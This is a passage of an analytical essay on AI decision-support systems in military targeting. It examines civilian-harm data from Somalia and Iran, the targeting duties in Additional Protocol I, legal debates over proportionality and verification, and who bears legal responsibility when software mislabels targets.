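The minimum death toll more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the larger number of strikes, and about 19 reflect the higher toll per strike.

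The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 14 per cent in the first period (roughly nine strikes) to more than 20 per cent in the second (just over thirty strikes). With numbers this small, chance could produce such a gap even if the underlying risk hadn't changed.

The rules for strikes also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, American forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Under the new rules, according to The Intercept (2019), they could attack anyone they deemed a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, with less vetting by other agencies. Lower-ranking commanders could approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Changes like these could raise both the number of strikes and the toll per strike without any AI.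 They also make it harder to compare the periods before and after Maven, because the new rules already applied for about eight months of the earlier period.

Later figures also suggest that the number of strikes depends largely on policy. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) counts 48 strikes during Joe Biden's four years as president and at least 207 since Trump returned to office in January 2025, although the US military had Maven throughout.

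The death counts are disputed. Airwars combines official statements with news reports, photographs, social media and military documents (The Intercept, 2020). US Africa Command had at the time admitted to only two civilian deaths, those of a woman and a child in April 2018, according to an article republished by Somaliland Current. Airwars' minimum count may miss deaths in remote areas, but if reporters paid more attention as the campaign grew, that would also have raised the recorded toll.

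Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and says that other factors contributed to the rise in deaths. Both conclusions are fair. The figures do not support Palantir's statement to Shabibi that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. They are also not good evidence that Maven caused the additional deaths, though readers may infer this from the article's headline.

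It may be impossible, even in principle, to separate software from policy, because looser rules permit more attacks and software helps find the targets for them. According to GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed about their civilian harm* (2026), Manson and Cukor, the former head of Project Maven, regard AI and policy as "absolutely interlinked".

### Fewer mistakes per target, more mistakes in total

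Total civilian harm equals the number of attacks multiplied by the average harm per attack. Suppose a staff without AI attacks 100 targets in a month and misidentifies 10 of them. With AI, it attacks 500 and misidentifies 20. The error rate falls from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, but the number of mistaken attacks doubles.

Total harm falls only if harm per attack shrinks faster than the number of attacks grows. If Maven made ten times as many strikes possible on the first day of the Iran war, as CSIS estimated, the average harm per strike would have had to fall by 90 per cent to keep the total unchanged. According to an Airwars analysis cited in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’*, the United States and Israel declared more targets hit in the first 100 hours of that campaign than the coalition against the Islamic State had in its first six months.

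A force that attacks more of the targets on its list may also move on to ones that matter less or that it knows less about. Better identification does not protect civilians whose deaths the commander has already accepted. If the army allows 15 civilian deaths for each junior fighter, as officers described in Gaza, a strike on a correctly identified fighter can still kill 15 civilians.

Defenders of the technology can reply that commanders decide how many targets to attack, and that more strikes do not always mean more deaths over a whole war. Heavy early strikes might shorten the fighting or destroy missiles that would have killed civilians elsewhere, and a precise strike might replace an artillery barrage. All of this is possible, so whether these systems increase total deaths depends on what the force would have done without them. But armed forces adopt them partly to attack faster. Schuyler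 Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg in 2024 that the benefit of algorithms is speed.

Albergotti compares the debate to the one about self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, though each accident attracts more attention. He also concedes that automation could cause deadly errors on a large scale. The comparison is weakest here because AI could lead a military to carry out many more attacks, while a safer car doesn't usually lead its owner to drive much more.

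### The data that would settle the question

Researchers would first need to know which strikes used AI, and the US military may not know this. In February 2024 an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Moore had said publicly that Maven helped identify the targets of that night's strikes, of which there were more than 85. When Airwars and The Independent asked about al-Rawi's death, a military spokesperson said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting, but then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

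The U.S. military investigates civilian deaths strike by strike. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes an official report that acknowledged those deaths in Yemen. But Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used in choosing the target.

A useful record would include what the software contributed, what analysts had concluded before they saw its output, which rules applied and how many civilian deaths the staff expected. Someone independent of the attacking unit would then have to establish who died. The records should also cover targets the staff rejected, because software that protects civilians does so by preventing attacks.

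With such records, researchers could compare strikes with and without AI under the same rules and against similar targets. Suppose that 1 in 7 strikes without AI harms civilians and that AI halves this share. Researchers would need about 300 strikes of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Airwars recorded only 217 strikes in Somalia over the four years. The Iran campaign, with more than 13,000 targets, would be large enough if some comparable strikes did not use AI.

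Without waiting for another war, armed forces could test whether AI helps a staff make fewer mistakes per target. They could take old target files whose errors are now known, including the one on the Minab school, mix them with files now known to be correct, and assign them at random to teams with and without AI. Most of the files should be correct, as they presumably are in practice, so that reviewers are as tempted to relax as they usually are. Only wartime records could show whether commanders used the time saved by AI to check their targets more carefully or to attack more of them.

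## What does the law of war require people to judge?

Even if such tests showed that software misidentified fewer targets than analysts did, lawyers would still disagree about whether a commander could let it decide what a building is or how many civilian deaths are too many. Some read the law of war as assigning these judgements to people. Others think it only sets standards that an attack must meet, whether a person or software makes the judgements. Both sides have to interpret a treaty completed in 1977, long before such software existed.

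### The duties in Additional Protocol I

*Additional Protocol I* supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and mainly covers wars between states. Its Article 48 contains the basic rule of distinction, which binds the warring parties at all times and covers objects as well as people.

Article 50 defines a civilian, roughly, as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces. Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A labourer who fires on soldiers loses that protection while he is fighting and regains it when he stops. Many lawyers hold that a member of an armed group whose regular role is to fight remains a lawful target between battles, until he leaves the group. A label such as "fighter" that was correct when the software assigned it can therefore go out of date.

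Article 52 sets a two-part test for objects. A building is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An image classifier might recognise the compound as a barracks, but an image of the roofs could not show what military advantage would come from destroying it this week.

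Under Articles 50 and 52, an attacker who is unsure must treat a person as a civilian and must presume that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use. Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption about people applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information.

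Software makes this vagueness harder to accept. A commander who approves attacks on 1,000 people, each with a 90 per cent chance of being a fighter, should expect about 100 of them to be civilians, but will not know which ones. Human analysts also made mistakes, but usually nobody had a figure for how often. The Protocol sets no percentage for how certain a commander must be. Still, the attacks would be hard to reconcile with the presumption if another hour of checking could have cleared half of those 100 people.

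Article 57 lists the precautions that an attacker must take. Its main duties each require somebody to answer a question:

| Provision | Duty | Question at the compound |
|---|---|---|
| 57(1) | Take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations | Who nearby could our operations endanger? |
| 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify the target | Is it a barracks, and could we find out more? |
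| 57(2)(a)(ii) | Choose means and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm | Would a smaller bomb or a later hour do? |
| 57(2)(a)(iii) | Refrain from attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm | Are the expected deaths excessive for what we would gain? |
| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive | Has anything changed since yesterday evening? |
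| 57(3) | Among targets offering a similar advantage, choose the one likely to endanger civilians least | Could we hit a supply depot outside the town instead? |

IIHL (2021), a contribution to a roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo, describes taking precautions as a continuous duty that usually lasts until the attack and sometimes through it. The duty applies to people who have the authority and the practical ability to take the precaution. Some states have declared that certain precautions concern only commanders above a given rank, but according to the contribution, there is no reason to read that limit into the text. On this view, if a junior officer can stop an attack and learns that families have moved into the target compound, the officer has to act on that information.

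More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol. The United States, Israel and Iran are not, so it does not bind them as a treaty. Customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as law, still binds them. According to the ICRC, customary rules on the conduct of hostilities exist alongside the Protocol and also apply to wars against armed groups. The United States and Israel accept distinction, proportionality and precautions as binding but contest some details, including the presumption in cases of doubt. The American position on that presumption shifted in July 2023, when the Pentagon revised its *Law of War Manual* to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

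### Who or what must do the judging?

The ICRC holds that people must make the legal determinations themselves, including whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. It accepts that they may use software to inform these decisions, and notes that the law requires them to assess information from all available sources. It therefore considers that someone who relies on a single system's output to decide that an object is a military objective is unlikely to have met this requirement.

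The legal scholar Eric Talbot Jensen takes the opposing view in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), arguing that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not require a human to perform it. He suggests that machines may in the future do that analysis as well as people or better, and argues that the legal standard should then be the best possible application of the rules rather than the best humans can manage. Jensen cites a 2019 speech in which Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, called human control a useful means of carrying out the law's principles but not an end in itself. Jensen is writing about autonomous weapons, but his reading extends easily to decision-support software, because a person still approves the attack.

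The text of Article 57 supports the ICRC on who bears the duties. It addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which in 1977 could only mean people. The drafters argued about which ranks this phrase should cover. As Jensen recounts, the Swiss delegation feared that it would burden junior officers with responsibilities that belonged to their superiors, and several other delegations agreed. Most delegations wanted one rule that would also cover close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide. The drafters were not choosing between people and machines, so their debate is weak evidence for either side.

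Other words in the article also seem to presuppose a mind. The proportionality rule concerns the harm that an attack "may be expected" to cause and the advantage "anticipated", and the duty to cancel arises when something "becomes apparent". Jensen could reply that these words only require an attack to be judged from before it happens, without hindsight. That would be a good answer for a forecast of deaths, which a machine can make and others can later check. But judging whether harm is "excessive" takes more than a forecast, because nobody can later measure excessiveness the way they can count the dead.

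However, Article 57 does not require the person who decides on an attack to do all the verifying. Officers rely on altimeters, maps and analysts. Jensen discusses an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which a fighter pilot is sent to bomb an enemy position after a targeting cell that includes a lawyer has reviewed it. The pilot may be unable to judge from the cockpit whether the position is military. If the law required everyone involved to make every judgement personally, most air operations would be illegal.

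The ICRC does not go that far, but the pilot's case fits its view because people in the targeting cell made the judgement. The two readings conflict when the cell has simply adopted the software's answer and the pilot relies on the cell. In that case, several people have approved the attack but none has judged whether the position is military. For Jensen this is acceptable if the software's analysis was good enough, but for the ICRC a required step is missing.

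In practice, the disagreement matters less for establishing facts than for weighing harm against advantage. Suppose that software identifies barracks correctly 99 times out of 100 and experienced officers 95 times. Under either reading, an officer who knows this and has no other evidence would be sensible to adopt the software's answer. No comparable test could show that a tool is good at deciding what harm is excessive. Blanchard and Bruun report broad recognition that the law lets people rely on automated tools to support and even carry out parts of the evaluations it requires, and wide acceptance that such reliance has limits. The most defensible reading of the text is that people owe all the duties but may establish facts with any tool they have good grounds to trust.

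### Verifying a target that software has proposed

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target begins well before a person checks the software's output. Most discussion of verification concerns that final check. Wolf divides verification into legal qualification, classification, and identification and location, and uses the reports about Lavender and Where's Daddy? as illustrations without assuming that they are accurate.

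*Legal qualification* means deciding which people or objects an attacker may lawfully target, such as "active members of this armed group". A mistake here affects everyone in the category. Wolf sees few signs that states intend to use AI for this step, so the ordinary precautions apply, such as legal advice and careful study of what the group's members do. But software can change the category without anyone deciding to. If engineers train it on examples that include civil servants, as one officer said happened with Lavender, it will flag a wider class of people than the one the lawyers approved.

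*Classification* means deciding who or what belongs to the category. The attacker first chooses a method, such as analysts alone or analysts with software, and then the features to look for. Some features are the facts that make a target lawful. If people are lawful targets because they are carrying munitions for an armed group, a system could look for people carrying munitions. Other features are proxies, which tend to accompany those facts. A uniform, for example, is usually a reliable proxy for membership of an army. A system that relies on weak proxies, such as frequent changes of phone, has to combine many of them. In Wolf's example, a person who shows all ten of a system's features has a 90 per cent chance of being a target. For someone who shows only nine, the chance may fall to 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which one is missing.

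Wolf's first precaution at this stage is to find out how often the system wrongly marks civilians as targets. Without that figure, a commander cannot tell how much any other precaution would help, or whether the errors are so frequent that using the system would amount to an indiscriminate attack. Further precautions include better features, training data that do not treat a whole ethnic group as suspect, and a higher threshold for marking someone as a target. Article 57 therefore governs the decision to lower that threshold to get a longer list, even if the person who makes it never sees a target file.

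Wolf distinguishes two ways a reviewer can catch a system's errors. The reviewer can look at some of the system's data and judge whether the result seems right, or can check a feature that the system has not used. The reported check that a Lavender target was male was of the second kind, though very weak. Checking new information is generally more promising than looking again at the same phone records.

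*Identification and location* establish that the person at a given place is the one on the list. Soldiers who meet an enemy in uniform usually do not need to know his name, but a system that selects people from a database has to get both the classification and the identity right. If nine in ten names on a list were correct, nine in ten alerts placed the right person at the address, and the errors were independent, a real target would be present in only about 81 per cent of strikes. Possible precautions include requiring a closer facial recognition match or confirming by camera who is carrying a phone.

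Some writers discuss the duty to verify mainly as a duty to establish what a target is. Wolf replies with the example of a factory that staff have carefully and correctly classified as military. Commanders order the pilots to attack from a great height to keep them safe, and the pilots bomb a similar-looking civilian factory instead. The classification would be worthless if the law did not also require care in finding the right building.

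The duty at each stage extends only to what is *feasible*, which lawyers usually define as what is practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf reads this as weighing the civilians a precaution would spare against its military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff or enemy fighters who escape. Suppose a slower method would halve the number of wrong names on a list of 1,000. If 200 are wrong, it would spare 100 people from mistaken selection. If 10 are wrong, it would spare five, for the same delay. The law could therefore require the slower method in the first case and not in the second.

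On this account, a force organised to attack hundreds of targets a day can argue that careful checks are infeasible because they would slow it down. But the force chose that pace, and the duty of constant care covers the planning of operations as well as individual attacks. An approaching missile is a much better excuse for skipping checks than a daily target quota. A commander also cannot blame a shortage of analysts for omitting checks that available software could do overnight.

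### Why "excessive" is not a number

In a new version of the compound case, the intelligence is correct and thirty fighters are asleep inside. Software predicts that the planned bomb would kill four civilians in and around the clinic across the road. Even if this forecast is good, the commander still has to decide whether four deaths would be excessive, which depends on more than the number of deaths.

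| Additional fact | Estimated civilian deaths | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| The fighters leave tomorrow to reinforce an assault | 4 | The advantage is large, so the attack is easier to justify |
| The group has spare housing and the fighters are recruits months from deployment | 4 | The advantage is smaller, and four deaths are more likely to be excessive |
| The clinic is the only one in the district and would have to close | 4 | The expected harm is much greater than the estimate shows |
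| A smaller bomb would achieve the same result and kill one civilian | 4 | The commander must use the smaller bomb if feasible, even if four deaths would not be excessive |

The same estimate can also describe different risks. An average of four deaths could mean that four people will almost certainly die, or that there is a 10 per cent chance of killing forty because ammunition in the barracks might explode. Reasonable commanders could treat these attacks differently.

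An army could try to turn the decision into a formula, for example by accepting one civilian death for every five fighters killed. Killing thirty fighters would then justify up to six civilian deaths, and the software could approve the attack. But somebody would have to choose the ratio, and the Protocol doesn't supply one. The formula would also give the same answer in the first two rows of the table, because it includes the number of fighters but not what killing them would achieve.

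Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, fears that targeting software will encourage this kind of thinking. She traces it back to the Vietnam War, when American forces tried to measure their progress with statistics on the control of villages and neglected what those statistics didn't measure. She also points to the *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander had to ask a superior for approval. In some American operations it was reportedly thirty.

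The cut-off was meant to send difficult decisions up the chain of command, not to define what was lawful. Dorsey argues that it could still become an anchor, making deaths below it seem acceptable. With a cut-off of thirty, an attack expected to kill 29 civilians would not need higher approval, even if the target were a single empty lorry and the attack plainly unlawful. The cut-off would also give nobody a reason to ask whether a different weapon could reduce the 29 to ten. Dorsey regards proportionality as a last safeguard, for use only when civilians remain at risk after the attacker has taken every feasible precaution. She worries that a staff with a casualty figure and a permitted maximum will compare the two without first looking for ways to reduce the harm.

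Defenders of the software can reply that commanders have used numerical estimates for decades. A commander who ignores them still has to guess how many people will die, and may guess less accurately. A number is also easier to check afterwards than a word such as "low". Dorsey accepts much of this. She agrees that estimates can inform a commander, and wants staff to compare them systematically with the harm that attacks caused.

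Her objection is therefore a weak argument against estimating harm, but a strong one against setting fixed limits and against treating an estimate as the whole of the harm. AI makes this last problem worse because it can produce a precise figure for every target on a long list, even those with poor data.

Woodcock's argument goes further, because it would apply even to very accurate software. She describes legal reasoning as a practice in which people apply rules to particular situations, give reasons and answer objections from others who know the same rules. She understands human agency as taking part in that practice. She concludes that a system that labels attacks "proportionate" or "disproportionate" is unfit for purpose, because it produces an answer without doing the reasoning the law requires. Systems that only supply information are less objectionable, but they can still influence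 a commander's reasoning by determining which facts the commander sees.

One of Woodcock's reasons is less convincing now than it was in 2023. She argued that machine learning compares each case with patterns in its training data and so cannot judge the case on its own terms. But a current language model can read the file on the compound and write several paragraphs about this clinic and these fighters, with objections and replies, that are better than what some officers would write.

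Her other reasons are stronger. Harm to civilians and military advantage have no common unit, and weighing them means placing a value on human life. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom Jensen quotes, explains that a system needs past cases with precise labels to learn which attacks are proportionate. The law's terms are too vague to supply those labels, and they leave room for expert judgement and later challenge. Engineers could use the decisions of past commanders, but the system would then learn what those commanders had tolerated. A model's written argument might still help a commander notice a neglected fact, but somebody would have to decide whether to accept the argument and be prepared to defend that decision.

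### What a reasonable commander may assume

Courts judge a commander's decision by the situation as it appeared to him at the time, even if he turned out to be mistaken. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic ordered the destruction of much of Finnmark, in northern Norway, because he believed that Soviet forces were close behind his retreating troops. He was wrong about the danger, but an American tribunal at Nuremberg applied this standard and acquitted him of that charge in 1948.

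An honest belief is not always enough. The legal standard is the *reasonable commander*, meaning what a competent commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. The standard leaves room for disagreement. A committee that advised the tribunal's prosecutor in 2000 thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would agree on the relative weight of military advantage and civilian injury.

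A reasonable commander can trust an altimeter without understanding its circuits, because technicians have tested it and know when it fails. A commander should likewise be able to trust an AI system that testers have tried on similar terrain, targets and data, if the commander knows the results. A confidence score cannot replace such tests. The ICRC gives the example of a system that reports with 85 per cent confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank that poses a threat, and recommends long-range artillery. The commander can read the score as a probability only if about 85 of every 100 such reports have proved correct in similar conditions. Even then, the commander cannot tell whether the 85 per cent refers to the vehicle being a tank or to its being a threat, and the recommendation does not show whether anyone lives near it.

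A commander also cannot reasonably assume that the software has made a check that nobody assigned to it. Some staff reportedly assumed this before the strike on the school at Minab. The absence of a warning is informative only if the system looks for the problem and usually finds it. The ICRC wants users to be able to compare an output with another source and to disregard the output if necessary.

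Opaque software may create a loophole. Woodcock points out that the reasons behind a system's output may not count as "reasonably available" information, because nobody can extract them. A commander could then seem more reasonable for knowing less. The 2000 committee, quoted by Wolf, took a stricter view of the duty. It concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets, and must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify those targets. On that view, a commander who relies on software whose reasons nobody can examine may already have failed when setting up the staff's procedures, even if each later approval looks reasonable on its own.

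Better software can also raise the standard a commander must meet. In *Deciding under algorithms*, Geairon considers an attack on an electrical substation that serves both an army and a city. Without a model of the grid, a commander could expect some disruption but might have little idea how long it would last or whom it would affect. Software that estimates the length of the power cut and identifies the hospitals and water pumps that depend on the substation makes that harm foreseeable, so the commander has to weigh it. Geairon concludes that AI leaves the rules unchanged but raises the level of diligence they require.

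The same software can miss harm that is poorly represented in its data. Geairon mentions improvised repairs and informal aid routes, which databases often omit. A model's prediction that a hospital will keep its power is some evidence, but the commander would still be wise to ask whether the model's data include the makeshift cable that now supplies the hospital.

### Whether weapons reviews cover the software

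Under Article 36 of the Protocol, a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States conducts similar reviews under its own policy. Article 36 clearly covers autonomous weapons, but Blanchard and Bruun report that its coverage of decision-support systems is less clear, especially for components such as a critical piece of software. They add that, as of 2025, states and experts had not addressed the question systematically.

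According to Blanchard and Bruun, the ICRC holds that states should review software built into a weapon platform as a means of warfare, and software that influences how forces use weapons as a method of warfare. This fits the article's purpose. A system that nominates people for attack can affect who dies far more than a new type of rifle would, so it would be odd to review the rifle and not the system.

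It is difficult to decide where review should stop, because weather forecasts and digital maps also influence how forces use weapons, and few lawyers would want to review every one of them. A workable limit would be to review only software whose normal output is a finding on which the lawfulness of an attack depends, such as "this man is a fighter" or "two civilians will die". That would include person-scoring, target recognition and collateral damage models, but not a program that calculates whether an aircraft has enough fuel. States have not agreed on this or any other limit.

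A state that accepted such a duty would still have to decide what the review should cover. A bomb's design seldom changes after its review, but an officer can lower a person-scoring system's threshold in an afternoon, so that it flags more people, and engineers may retrain an image classifier overnight. A review that found the software lawful at one threshold, with analysts examining the evidence behind each name, would not show that it was lawful at a lower threshold with a 20-second check of each name.

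## Who is legally responsible when the machine's judgement was wrong?

Even carefully reviewed software will sometimes be wrong, and people may die as a result. Who is legally responsible for those deaths depends on which kind of law applies, because a claim against a state, a war-crimes charge and a lawsuit against a manufacturer each require different proof. An invented incident shows the differences.

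Eleven vehicles leave a besieged town at night, carrying families and their belongings. A company's model, which scans drone video for supply columns, labels them "military convoy" with a score of 84. Two weeks earlier, a targeting officer lowered the alert threshold from 90 to 80 because the staff wanted more targets. According to the company's test report, 4 of every 100 convoys the model flagged at a threshold of 90 were civilian, compared with 12 of every 100 at 80. The officer has read the report, but the commander has not. An analyst watches the video for three minutes and sees nothing that contradicts the label. A legal adviser confirms that a military supply column is a lawful target. The commander approves the attack, and 31 civilians die.

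### The state answers for its forces

International law treats some people's conduct as the conduct of their state, which lawyers call *attribution*. A state is responsible when such conduct breaches one of its international obligations. The armed forces are an organ of the state, so the state answers for what soldiers do in that role, even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders.

Pacholska (2022) argues in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* that AI raises no special problem here. The commander's decision to attack the convoy is the state's decision, whether the original mistake came from the model, the analyst or both. The families would not have to identify a culprit, and they would have to prove intent only if the rule at issue refers to it.

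Lawyers disagree about whether breaching the rule of distinction requires intent. Some read the rule as purely objective, so a state breaks it by directing an attack at people who turn out to be civilians. Others think that directing an attack at civilians implies some intent, so an honest and reasonable mistake is no breach. Pacholska finds modest support for the view that intent matters. In 2005 the commission that decided claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but it looked for evidence of deliberate or indiscriminate attacks and found too little. Israel, New Zealand and the United States also take into account what the commander believed at the time.

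Pacholska imagines villagers fleeing an armed group after dark and approaching a military base, some carrying machetes for protection. The base's defence system flags them as a threat, they ignore the warnings, and human sentries confirm that they look hostile. The commander then orders the base to fire. If nobody could have done more to check in time, Pacholska considers it defensible to say that the state has broken no rule. The villagers' families would then have no claim, whether the software or the sentries had been wrong.

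The convoy families have a much better case. The vehicles were not threatening anyone, and the drone could have followed them until daylight. The state probably breached its duty to do everything feasible to verify the target, whichever reading of the rule of distinction is right. The false label was not a malfunction, because the model was wrong at the rate given in its test report, 12 times in 100. The state might still claim that it was, since international law can excuse a state when a weapon fails mechanically in a way that nobody could have prevented.

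A state that breaches the law owes reparation, but the families would struggle to find a court that could order it. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Foreign courts generally grant a state immunity for what its armed forces do in war, as the International Court confirmed in 2012 in a dispute between Germany and Italy. Governments are often protected from such claims in their own courts too. American law, for instance, bars damages claims against the government that arise from combat.

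Governments sometimes compensate victims without accepting legal responsibility. Iran sued the United States after the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Flight 655. In 1996 the United States settled, agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the Iranian victims' families without admitting liability. Pacholska points out that states make such *ex gratia* payments, made without acknowledging a legal duty, even after obvious violations. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. American investigators concluded that the forces involved had violated the law of war, but the government described its payments to the victims as condolences.

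### War crimes require a guilty mind

A state can break the law of war without any individual committing a crime. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires both intent and knowledge for a conviction. Article 30 defines knowledge as awareness that a fact exists or that a consequence will follow "in the ordinary course of events". The war crime of attacking civilians also requires that the attacker meant civilians to be the target, whereas the commander in the example meant to destroy an enemy supply column.

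Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the required mental element. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, ask whether reliance on faulty AI output is a *reasonable* mistake of fact, but Article 32 does not require the mistake to be reasonable. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, concludes that an honest mistake defeats liability even if it was grossly negligent, as when a soldier attacks an ambulance believing it is an enemy tank. Reasonableness still matters as evidence, because the weaker the grounds for a belief, the less likely a court is to accept that the accused really held it.

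The targeting officer, by contrast, lowered the threshold knowing that about one flagged convoy in eight would be civilian. Lawyers call it *recklessness* when someone consciously takes an unjustified risk. Recklessness is probably not enough under the Rome Statute, because ICC judges have interpreted Article 30 as requiring virtual certainty that the consequence will follow. But in the case of General Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, though negligence was not. The officer's guilt could therefore depend on which court heard the case.

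Repeated use complicates the requirement of virtual certainty. Suppose the commander does read the test report and then approves attacks on 50 flagged convoys in a month. If the errors are independent and the reviewers catch none of them, about six of the convoys will be civilian, and the chance that all 50 are military is only about 1 in 600. The commander would not know that any particular convoy was civilian, but would be virtually certain that some were. A prosecutor could argue that this counts as knowledge, and the defence would reply that each order was aimed at vehicles that were probably military. The defence's argument seems stronger on the wording of the Rome Statute. A prosecutor might do better to charge the commander with launching indiscriminate attacks, which the ICRC lists as a war crime under customary law.

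National military law also contains lesser offences. American service members, for example, can be prosecuted for negligently failing in their duties, but commanders often choose milder measures. After the attack on the Kunduz hospital, which killed 42 people, the US military disciplined 16 of its personnel administratively but brought no criminal charges.

### Bo's gap and Heller's objection

*Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) describes how a war crime involving AI can leave no one criminally responsible. If the people who develop and use a system neither intend nor know of the unlawful harm, the definitions of war crimes do not cover what they did. Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, writes mainly about autonomous weapons but argues that decision-support systems raise similar problems. Because so many people share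 control, prosecutors may struggle to establish who launched the attack, what that person knew and what caused the mistake.

In the convoy case, the commander ordered the attack without knowing the error rate, which the targeting officer knew. Courts do not normally convict anyone of a crime by combining one person's act with another person's knowledge. The analyst and the legal adviser knew even less about the model, and each could reasonably say that somebody else was responsible for testing it.

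Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, does not deny that such gaps exist, but he argues that human error leaves the same ones, so they count against AI only if it makes them larger. A drone operator who kills mourners at a funeral in the genuine belief that they are Taliban fighters is not a war criminal, and neither is a bombardier whose bombs drift into a village on an unexpected wind.

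A German case supports Heller. In September 2009 Colonel Georg Klein ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers the Taliban had stolen near Kunduz, after an informant reported that only insurgents were present. The strike killed dozens of people, many of them civilians. German prosecutors closed their investigation in 2010 because Klein had believed no civilians were at the site, and in 2016 Germany's highest civil court rejected the victims' claims for damages. The informant's mistake had the same legal effect as the model's label would have in the convoy case.

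Heller adds that a conviction can be easier when many people are involved, because only one of them needs to have had the guilty mind. In his example, an autonomous weapon confuses police uniforms with military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know about this weakness but the programmer did, so Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. This is doubtful, because the officer committed no crime for the programmer to aid. The Rome Statute does allow a court to convict someone who commits a crime through an innocent person, but the programmer would still need the required intent and knowledge, and being aware that a model sometimes confuses uniforms falls well short of that.

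His point about repeated errors is more convincing. An operator who keeps using a system after it has unexpectedly attacked civilians can hardly claim not to have known that it might do so again. Digital records could also show who lowered the threshold before the convoy attack and how long the analyst had the video open, which people might misremember or lie about.

Bo accepts that human warfare already has an accountability gap, but she does not accept that anyone should treat it as inevitable. Calling an attack a "mistake" can hide failures in how a whole organisation selects targets. She also doubts that anyone can compare the human and machine gaps, because there are few statistics on human targeting errors, and human and machine errors are hard to separate. In the convoy case, the false label and the three-minute review together caused the mistake.

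She expects criminal law to place more weight on failures to supervise and on whether people could foresee the risk. Courts may also blame the wrong person. Bo cites research on air accidents which found that blame stayed with pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* warns that responsibility may be harder to apportion for a joint human-machine decision than for a decision to deploy an autonomous weapon. In the convoy case, a prosecutor might charge the analyst, the last person to look at the video, even though the targeting officer had tripled the rate of such errors.

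Heller (2025) replies in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that whether decision-support systems help or hamper people is an empirical question, and that automation bias is a problem only when the recommendation is wrong.

Heller is right that AI did not create the legal gap. If a human analyst had misidentified the convoy in good faith, the commander would have had the same defence. But software that leads a force to attack many more targets can increase the number of deaths for which nobody is criminally responsible. Comparing only liability for war crimes also leaves out lesser forms of accountability. A superior can question or remove a careless analyst, but an officer who relied on the software's wrong label may have done exactly what the procedures required.

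### What the finding on Minab adds

The UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States struck the school at Minab while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", according to the passage quoted in The New Republic's *U.N. Finds Trump Likely Committed War Crimes in Iran War*. This is recklessness, which the mission had to rely on because there was no public evidence that anyone on the targeting staff knew the building was a school.

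News reports differ on this point. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* says the mission found intent to strike a civilian target. The mission did infer from the repeated hits that the school building was the intended point of impact. But this shows only that the missiles hit the building the staff had selected, and the staff may still have believed it was military. The mission cited the failure to update the target database and verify the building as evidence of recklessness. According to Truthout, it also relied on actions and statements by President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth that dismissed practices for avoiding civilian harm.

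Human Rights Watch had argued in March that the strike could not be reduced to "a blameless mistake". If courts adopted the mission's reasoning, a force that knew its information might be wrong could not escape liability just because nobody had checked. The same would apply to the convoy, where the test report had quantified the risk.

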